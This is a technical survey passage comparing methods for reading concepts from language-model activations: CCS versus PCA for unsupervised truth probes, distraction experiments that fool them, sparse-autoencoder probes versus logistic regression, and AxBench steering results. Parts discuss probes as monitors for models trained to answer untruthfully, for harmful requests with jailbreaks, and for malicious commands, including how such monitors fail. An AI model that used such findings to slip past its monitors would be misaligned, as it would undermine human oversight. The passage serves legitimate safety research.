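The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Both terms are needed, because a probe could bring the confidence loss to zero by calling everything false. For a pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. Burns and colleagues ran the search from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

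To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and says "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. That happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Both probabilities use the same θ and b, so the rule reduces to

θᵀ(x̃⁺ − x̃⁻) > 0

The constant b drops out, leaving a direction applied to the difference between the partners. The PCA variant in the same paper, CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component), has the same form, so CCS and CRC-TPC differ only in how they choose the direction. CCS searches for one with a low loss, and CRC-TPC takes the one along which the pair differences vary most.

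### What the original scores showed

Burns and colleagues used ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer, covering sentiment, topics, inference, story endings, common sense and questions about a passage. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Prompting" means asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities of the two answers, after moving the cut-off so that each answer comes up half the time.

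| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| PCA on pair differences (CRC-TPC) | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that PCA was roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the CCS paper's own experiments (recounted in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*). The averages in the table give 98.5%. That ratio somewhat overstates how close PCA comes to CCS, since guessing already scores 50%. CCS beat prompting by 4 points and PCA beat it by 2.9, nearly three quarters as much. By either measure, contrast pairs and a standard method account for most of the result.

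Burns and colleagues reported the PCA scores in the main text and took them as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations, which is a reasonable reading. But it was a reader who drew attention to what the scores implied about the consistency loss.

CCS did have some advantages over PCA. Its accuracy varied less across prompt wordings, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points against 4.1 for PCA. It also scored 77.6% on a sixth model, T0, where PCA scored 65.3%. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The T0 gap is also weak evidence that the CCS loss helps, because a third method reached 79.0% on T0 without it, by looking for a direction along which the pair differences form two clusters.

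Burns and colleagues also found that CCS withstood misleading prompts. When they put a series of absurd answers before each question, UnifiedQA's prompting accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But PCA fell by just 2.1 points on UnifiedQA, and its average over the five models changed by 0.1 points, so most of the resistance came from reading activations instead of outputs. It is unclear whether the prompts misled the models or confused them, because correct answers in the same position had similar effects.

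PCA is not entirely free of the consistency idea, however. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show this by expanding the quantity that PCA maximises. Let X and Y be the scores of the two partners along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when partners' scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The near-tie therefore shows that a special loss adds little once someone has built the pairs and subtracted one partner from the other, not that consistency is irrelevant.

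### Random probes and multiple answers

Burns and colleagues hadn't tested probes with random directions. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested them on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Random probes averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets. This is partly because each probe is scored with the better of its two possible labellings, so none can score below 50%.

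The rest reflects how prominent the right answer was. If the right answer accounts for about half of the variance in the pair differences, and the other variation is normally distributed and spread over many directions, a random direction averages 75% accuracy. A good direction is easy to find under those conditions, so comparing any method with 50% makes it look better than it is.

One CCS author replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Both points are fair, but they concern how much CCS improves on chance, and PCA had already achieved nearly the same improvement.

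Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. This seems to be evidence against the hope that a model has only a few truth-like features, which someone could check one by one.

The CCS author disagreed, arguing that the 20 probes might all sort the questions in the same way, since many directions can separate the same two clusters. Roger also found that removing the single direction given by the difference in means reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%, which supports this reading. So the 20-probe experiment shows that CCS doesn't identify a unique direction, but it doesn't show that the model has 20 different notions of truth.

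Roger's measurement of the loss on new questions is more damaging to the original explanation. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.2, and the trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that. They often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. They still tended to answer correctly, because the answer depends only on which probability is higher. If a probe breaks the consistency rule on new questions and remains accurate, its accuracy can't depend on obeying the rule there. The author responded that CCS is a way of clustering unlabelled questions, so researchers can include the questions they care about in the training set. This defends the use of CCS but doesn't support the claim that the learned probabilities behave like beliefs.

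Roger also found that one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each dataset. CCS had therefore found something shared across tasks, but it was still unclear whether that was the model's belief.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't distinguish knowledge from other features. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

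p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answer to each question is h, which has nothing to do with truth.

A second theorem extends the result to probes that are imperfect. Take any probe and any set of questions, and replace p with 1 − p for both partners of each question in the set. The consistency loss stays the same, since the two probabilities miss adding up to 1 by the same amount in the other direction. The answers to those questions all flip. By choosing the set, one can turn the original probe into any classifier at no cost. (The proof uses a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. The original rewards only values near 0.)

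The theorems do not determine which probe the search will find. CCS can use only linear probes, and an arbitrary rule may not correspond to any direction in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but they refute the argument that low loss is itself a reason to think a probe has found knowledge. Whether a probe has found knowledge therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Banana, shed and Alice

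Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They used film reviews, questions about a passage and a topic-classification dataset, and ran each method with 50 random seeds. They applied PCA and k-means to pair differences.

The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, with both prompts in a pair getting the same word. On Chinchilla with film reviews, PCA, k-means and CCS all classified sentiment well before the words were added, but their accuracy was about 50% afterwards. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS's results varied with the random seed, and for a substantial number of seeds it identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

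The apparent problem with this result is that neither CCS nor PCA should have been able to find "Banana", because both partners contain the word. A probe that simply detected it would give the partners equal probabilities and have a high consistency loss. Subtracting one partner from the other should also cancel the word.

In reply to this objection, the authors said that the probe had learned a combination of the added word and the answer. Let a be +1 for the text that says "positive" and −1 for its partner, and let b be +1 if the added word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed". If the model has a direction for the product ab, partners have opposite values on it, as the loss requires. The product's average over all the "positive" texts is zero, so normalisation doesn't remove it. The difference between partners is 2b, which reveals the word. This is the probe constructed in the first theorem,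 and Laurito and colleagues give the same explanation.

Truth has the same structure. If s is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the product a × s indicates whether the text's final claim is true. Negation doesn't distinguish a × s from a × b, and a normalisation that removed every such product would also remove truth. The explanation assumes that the model represents the combination of an irrelevant word and the answer in a separate direction. The researchers said that unpublished plots supported this, but they didn't claim that models represent every pair of features this way.

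The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion on Chinchilla and failed to predict the sentiment. A probe might do this without representing anyone's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that it could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

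The results were less uniform elsewhere. On the topic dataset with Chinchilla, PCA and k-means still found the right answer despite the added words "Banana" and "Shed". The added words affected the instruction-trained T5 less, and Alice had to state her view five times before it had a clear effect. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS seeds matched her answers on company texts, while PCA and k-means mostly found the right topic.

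Farquhar and colleagues reported every CCS seed, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the one with the lowest loss, so the later paper makes CCS look more erratic than it might be in use. Farquhar and colleagues also measured logistic regression on its own training data, where a good score is easy to get in so many dimensions, so its score is weak evidence that the right answer was still readable. Laurito and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In their version of the added-word test, logistic regression scored 94% on held-out examples from the model Mistral-7B, while CCS and PCA were close to chance.

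Farquhar and colleagues also checked how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two methods with accuracies u and v that made errors independently would agree on a fraction uv + (1 − u)(1 − v) of questions, or 58% if both are right 70% of the time. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods would. This is only weak evidence that they find similar directions, because any two classifiers reading the same activations will tend to fail on the same hard questions. The algebra and the shared failures are better evidence.

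None of this undermines the finding that activations carry information about correct answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) supports it with models trained to output something other than the truth in certain contexts. Probes fitted to their middle layers on truthful examples, with or without labels, also worked on untruthful ones. Contrast pairs are still useful because they make the information easy to find. PCA matched CCS on ordinary datasets, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because both methods failed when something else in the text was more prominent than the truth.

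### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the normalisation by clustering the pairs and subtracting the "Yes" and "No" means separately within each cluster. They clustered on the average of each pair's two partners, which hides truth because every pair contains one true and one false text. If all the texts in a cluster contain "Banana", the product ab is constant among its "Yes" texts, and subtracting their mean removes it.

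The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B. The first test used pairs of random words in place of "Banana" and "Shed".

| Test and method | Original normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion, PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The repair helps a great deal with random words, where PCA again does at least as well as CCS. With Alice's opinion, CCS gains 21 points and PCA gains almost nothing, so the consistency loss may be useful here. Logistic regression reached 0.85 on that test. Laurito and colleagues found Alice's opinion to be a weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had, and they couldn't reproduce the experiment about companies on any of three models.

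Cluster normalisation can only remove a distraction that divides the texts into clusters. It made no difference when the prompt changed the quality of the answers. With either normalisation, PCA scored 0.66 on a dataset of common claims when the prompt was plain and 0.79 when it included instructions to avoid popular myths. A direct reading of the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions.

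### Newer methods and harder tests

Later work moved from probes to methods that use the model's own predictions. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), published in 2025, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. When the training sets were small, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure that asks the model for labels, puts them into the next prompt as examples, and repeats. Its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce.

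Canavan and colleagues tested this repeated prompting alongside CCS, PCA, random probes and several combinations, mostly on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They built their datasets to include features that are common in practice but rare in benchmarks.

One was a distraction that is prominent in the model. In school mathematics problems, adding a note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted political statements more by political leaning than by factual correctness, even though the prompt was about correctness. Combinations of many principal components avoided this error, but they failed on a similar test with online comments, where toxicity was the distraction.

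Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no factual answers and should get middling scores from a good method. Some methods ranked the mathematics well, with AUROC above 0.8, but none of those working without labels for the task was clearly less confident about the politics. According to a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), repeated prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

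The last was imbalance, since anyone looking for rare misconduct will have training data that is almost entirely harmless. This should be a problem for CCS and PCA, because if every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" text is true, and subtracting the "Yes" average removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. Both methods got significantly worse when all the mathematics solutions in the training set were correct. When all the solutions were wrong, they did as well as with a balanced set or better, although by the same argument they should have failed there too.

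Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. An ordinary supervised probe, trained instead on labelled statements of the form "x is larger than y", separated safe from malicious commands with an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data.

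## Do sparse autoencoder features make better classifiers than logistic regression?

Canavan and colleagues' supervised probe transferred unevenly, which suggests that a probe with correct labels can still learn something that holds only for its training set. One proposed remedy is to train the probe on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of on the activations.

### Why a few latents might be enough

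A logistic regression probe on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, has about 3,500 weights, too many for a few dozen labelled examples to determine. An SAE could narrow the choice. If one latent already represents "this sentence is ungrammatical", the probe only has to pick it out, which should take few examples. Wrong labels should also do less harm, because a probe that uses a handful of meaningful latents can't easily fit random mistakes.

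An SAE loses some information because it never reconstructs an activation perfectly. So there was little reason to expect a probe on latents (an SAE probe) to beat a probe on activations when clean data were plentiful. Researchers hoped the SAE probe would do better when training data were scarce, noisy or unlike the data it would later classify.

### Early results in favour

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They summarised each prompt by the highest value each latent reached on any token (max-pooling), and did the same with each coordinate of the activations for comparison. Latents did about as well as activations or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but max-pooled latents did slightly worse on a set labelled "human".

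Latents showed the clearest gain over activations when Bricken and colleagues translated synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in formats such as base64. On these prompts, the classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96 and the one on activations 0.90. They had trained that SAE on mostly biology data, and they asked readers to treat the whole report as preliminary.

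Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels then tested SAE probes on more than 60 datasets during a two-week research sprint. Their post was originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Across datasets and training sizes, SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary methods 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets, and on more than 60% when they flipped more labels.

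The small-data result was weaker than it sounds, because SAE probes also lost by the largest margins there. And a count of wins relies on test scores, which a researcher with 20 labelled examples doesn't have when choosing a method.

### The test on 113 datasets

The two and three co-authors later expanded the sprint into a paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions. Some questions are easy, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard for a probe, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically implies another.

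They took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text, at layer 20, where ordinary probes had done best. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had roughly 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. To choose which latents a probe could use, they computed for each latent i

sᵢ = |average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples|

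where zᵢ is the latent's value, and kept the k latents with the largest sᵢ. This is the difference in means again, applied to latents one at a time. They then trained logistic regression on the selected latents, with k set to 16 or 128.

The baselines were five methods applied to the activations themselves: logistic regression, logistic regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten candidate settings. Logistic regression performed best most often.

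### The quiver of arrows

To decide whether SAE probes were worth having, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the quiver of arrows, in which each method is an arrow:

1. Train the five ordinary methods and score each on validation examples, which are labelled examples held back from training.
2. Pick the method with the highest validation AUROC and record its AUROC on separate test examples.
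3. Add SAE probes to the set of methods and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.91 on test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. A researcher who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and gets 0.89 on test, which is 0.02 lower than if logistic regression had been the only option. If they had tried many SAE probes and reported whichever scored best on the test examples, some would have beaten logistic regression by luck.

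This procedure can slightly disadvantage SAEs, since each additional probe raises the chance of selecting one that scored well on validation by luck. We also learn little from it at the smallest training sizes, where most methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. But they also compared the best SAE probe with the best ordinary method without the selection step, and SAE probes still did worse on average.

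Validation scores are unreliable for choosing a probe when the labels are corrupted or the test examples come from a different distribution. In those two cases, the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe chosen in advance, instead of using validation scores to select from a set of probes.

| Condition | What varied | How they compared | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
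| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Quiver | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; slight average loss |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain at any size |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Direct contest | No average gain at any level |
| Distribution shift | New language, names or style, on 8 datasets | Direct contest | Often worse than logistic regression |

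In the hard conditions, the quiver picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, so lack of use doesn't explain the lack of a gain. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar overall in the first four conditions, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets. The researchers didn't repeat the distribution-shift test on Llama.

The label-noise result reversed most sharply between the sprint and the paper, but the two experiments also had different setups. The sprint used an SAE with 1 million latents and kept 100 of them, while the paper used one with 16,000 and kept 128, on a larger set of datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) gives another reason for dropping the claim. SAE probes won on some very noisy datasets, but researchers couldn't have reliably identified those datasets from validation scores, so they wouldn't have known when to use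 the probes.

One reader of that post objected that using layer 20 for every dataset is unfair, because a concept may have its own latent at another layer. At layer 20, an ordinary probe can make up for that by combining many weakly related directions, but a probe limited to a few latents can't. Someone who replied agreed that the choice of layer favours ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference. Nobody in that exchange had run the test with several layers.

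### Why the latents travelled badly

The "living room" dataset shows what went wrong under distribution shift. One latent separated English texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The latent was closer to a detector for the English words "living room" than for living rooms in general. Kantamneni and Engels had already noticed in the sprint that SAE probes did badly on translated text, which they blamed on mostly English SAE training data.

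That would also explain why Bricken and colleagues got the opposite result on translated prompts. Their SAE was trained on far more text about the relevant subject, and their classifier used every token of the prompt. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation is a guess.

Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether their probes had relied on irrelevant latents. They had one language model describe each of a probe's top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a logic dataset, much less than the shift had lowered it. The ranking was also unreliable. For "living room", the latent ranked last, described as relating to laboratory equipment, did better on the French texts than the other seven.

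### How the other advantages shrank

Bricken and colleagues' comparison had a weak point in the way it pooled activations. A latent's highest value in a prompt means something, namely that the concept appeared strongly somewhere. The highest value of a single activation coordinate has no such meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that max-pooling works poorly on activations and replaced it with a small attention probe:

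score = Σₜ aₜ (vᵀxₜ), with aₜ = exp(qᵀxₜ) / Σₛ exp(qᵀxₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and v and q are directions learned in training. The direction v measures the concept, as in any linear probe, and q determines how much each token counts.

When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of a random sample of datasets. Max-pooling the SAE latents across the whole text raised that to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text and validation scores chose between the pooled and last-token versions of each type of probe. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets but lists scores for 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The table gives the AUROC for four of these datasets.

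| Dataset | Logistic regression, last token | SAE probe, max-pooled | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Sentence pairs with no logical relation | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

In the first three rows, most of the apparent advantage of SAEs comes from reading the whole text. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might help both kinds of classifier, but they hadn't tried it.

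Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets when they pooled latents over the text and reduced each to on or off. The ordinary probes used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-or-off step and found that it made SAE probes worse. Pooling may not explain the whole disagreement. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the two studies also differed in how they represented the texts, which latents they selected and which classifiers they trained.

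Another early claim was that SAE probes reveal faults in datasets. CoLA is a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and Engels found a latent that responds to ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent errors were mistakes in CoLA's labels, such as labelling "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. They then listed the sentences where ordinary logistic regression disagreed most confidently with the labels, and found the same kind of mistakes, including that sentence.

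One result from CoLA did hold up. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted about 25% of the labels. On those contradicted sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent SAE probe did, and the probe did considerably better than logistic regression. The original argument predicts this result, because one latent has too little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes. But the methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on those with correct labels. It would be useful for finding suspicious labels but no better than the other methods at checking grammar. The majority vote is also an uncertain standard, since the sprint post reports that the models' judgments changed with the wording of the question.

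The result was similar on a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. The best latent, with an AUROC of 0.82, mostly detected full stops, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. The logistic regression probe's highest-scoring tokens, out of 2.8 million from ordinary text, also pointed to punctuation.

SAEs keep a practical advantage for this kind of work because public websites already describe their latents, so a researcher can look up what a probe relies on in minutes. Kantamneni and Engels also expect the logistic regression trick to miss an accidental clue that is only the second or third most important. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting and counted toward "harmless". Adding such instructions to harmful prompts made both kinds of classifier call nearly all of them harmless. Phrases they found by inspecting single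 activation coordinates, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective. They didn't try running a whole probe over ordinary text, which is a stronger competitor to SAEs than inspecting single coordinates.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, ran its own test at about the same time. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect when a user asks for something harmful. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both.

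The model was the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Many of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises the probes hadn't seen. They expected the test set to favour SAEs, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less chance to learn quirks of the training prompts.

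An ordinary linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. It was almost perfect both on prompts like the training ones and on new prompts. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training prompts. Probes with between 5 and 20 latents were nearly perfect on prompts like the training ones but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

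To test whether the SAE had lost the relevant information, the team also trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations. These probes could use everything the latents preserve, with no limit on the number of latents.

| | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
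| Drop when using Gemma Scope reconstructions | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop when using reconstructions after chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss appears only on new prompts, where it is substantial. So the SAE had discarded some of the information that made the ordinary probe generalise, as well as spreading the concept over too many latents.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best have tied it. That probe also benefited from the SAEs, because Smith and colleagues noticed while inspecting latents that only their harmless training prompts included questions, and they removed this and similar clues before training the final probes. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison against SAEs, though they think they could have found the clues without them.

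The team decided to stop prioritising fundamental research on SAEs for the time being, but kept them as one tool among others. They judged that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. They wrote that their probing results alone would not have been enough, and also cited the 113-dataset study and negative results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed with their reading of the experiment. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts might not give probes that generalise better. In his view, the test refutes the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs. Nanda replied that a narrow loss wouldn't have bothered him, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed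 to find the right concepts. The reconstruction figures partly support Nanda, because a perfect SAE would not have lost the 0.048, but they don't address Marks's point about sparse probes. Marks and Nanda both still thought SAEs could be useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, which neither study was designed to measure.

### Newer autoencoders

Smith and colleagues suggested that the model may not use "harmful intent" as a concept, in which case an SAE could work properly and still have no latent for it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features, so that a correct latent exists for every concept tested. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is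 1. So the gap doesn't depend on testing concepts the model doesn't use. But logistic regression learned from well over a million labelled activations here, so the test doesn't cover cases where labels are scarce.

Better SAE designs might still close the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested a new design on Gemma-2-2B. The design passes each activation through a learned linear map before matching it against the dictionary, and uses the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activation. On the 36 classification tasks in the SAEBench benchmark, it beat both earlier SAEs and "dense activations". On the 113 datasets, it improved only marginally on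 earlier SAEs, and at layer 20 a larger version did worse than a 2024 design.

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including theirs, have addressed the objections from 2025. Their results don't establish this, because they use "dense activations" to mean a probe limited to a few coordinates of the activation, the same number as the SAE probe has latents. This comparison fairly tests whether single latents are more informative than single coordinates. But the method that beat SAEs in 2025 was logistic regression on all the coordinates, which they didn't run.

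Small differences between SAE designs are hard to measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how much common SAE scores change when only the random seed changes, and how well they track the truth on artificial data. A version of the 113-dataset test was the most reliable score, but even it was of limited use for telling apart variants of the same design, so a modest improvement since 2023 could have gone unnoticed.

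Ordinary probes may also have a weakness that these datasets don't expose. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of familiar concepts, such as A with C when a probe was trained only on A with B and B with C. Under superposition, a concept that is linearly separable in the underlying features may not be linearly separable in the activations. In the paper's simulations, linear classifiers could fit the training combinations well and then fail badly on new ones. SAEs also failed, even when their training included the correct latent values. Sparse coding, an older technique, worked in a small example. It has no encoder and instead searches, separately for each activation, for the few dictionary directions that best reconstruct it.

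## Do averages and prompts beat learned features at finding and steering concepts?

Smith and colleagues raised the possibility that an SAE has no latent for "harmful intent" because the model doesn't use that concept. AxBench, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues, largely avoids this problem by taking its concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. It also tests steering, where SAEs had looked promising. When Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models in 2024, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

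### How AxBench works

The benchmark uses the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers from each and 500 concepts per layer. A typical concept is "references to rental services and associated equipment". Each concept is the automatically generated description of a latent, so it should have a latent of its own.

Each concept comes with 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by answering instructions while working the concept into each response. The negatives are Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. The test set has about 72 examples per concept and adds hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about roots in mathematics, a hard negative might mention the roots of a tree.

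For steering, Gemma answers everyday instructions while a method tries to bring in the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how relevant it is to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any rating is zero. In one example, Gemma had to explain natural selection while expressing positive feelings. With a steering prompt its answer got ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. Steering with an SAE latent produced a cheerful report on natural selection as a well-attended event, with ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 1.2.

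Methods that add a vector also require choosing its strength. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best one on five other instructions.

The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train a small number of extra parameters, which LoRA uses to change the model's weights and LoReFT uses to change its activations.

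| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on the positive answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |
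| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |

### What the detection scores show

The plain SAE entry uses the latent whose description supplied the concept, and it falls far behind the difference in means. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training labels to pick the latent with the highest AUROC, the SAE's average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed 90% of the gap with the difference in means. Most of the SAE's deficit therefore came from a lack of labels. The SAE usually contained a latent that detected the concept well, but it was not the one whose description matched. Wu and colleagues accept that this is partly because the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

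The bag-of-words classifier applies logistic regression to word counts from the same 144 examples. It averaged 0.914 and beat the label-selected latents at two of the four layers. Prompting here also uses only the input text, which GPT-4o-mini rates for the concept. Prompting reached 0.929 without any training examples.

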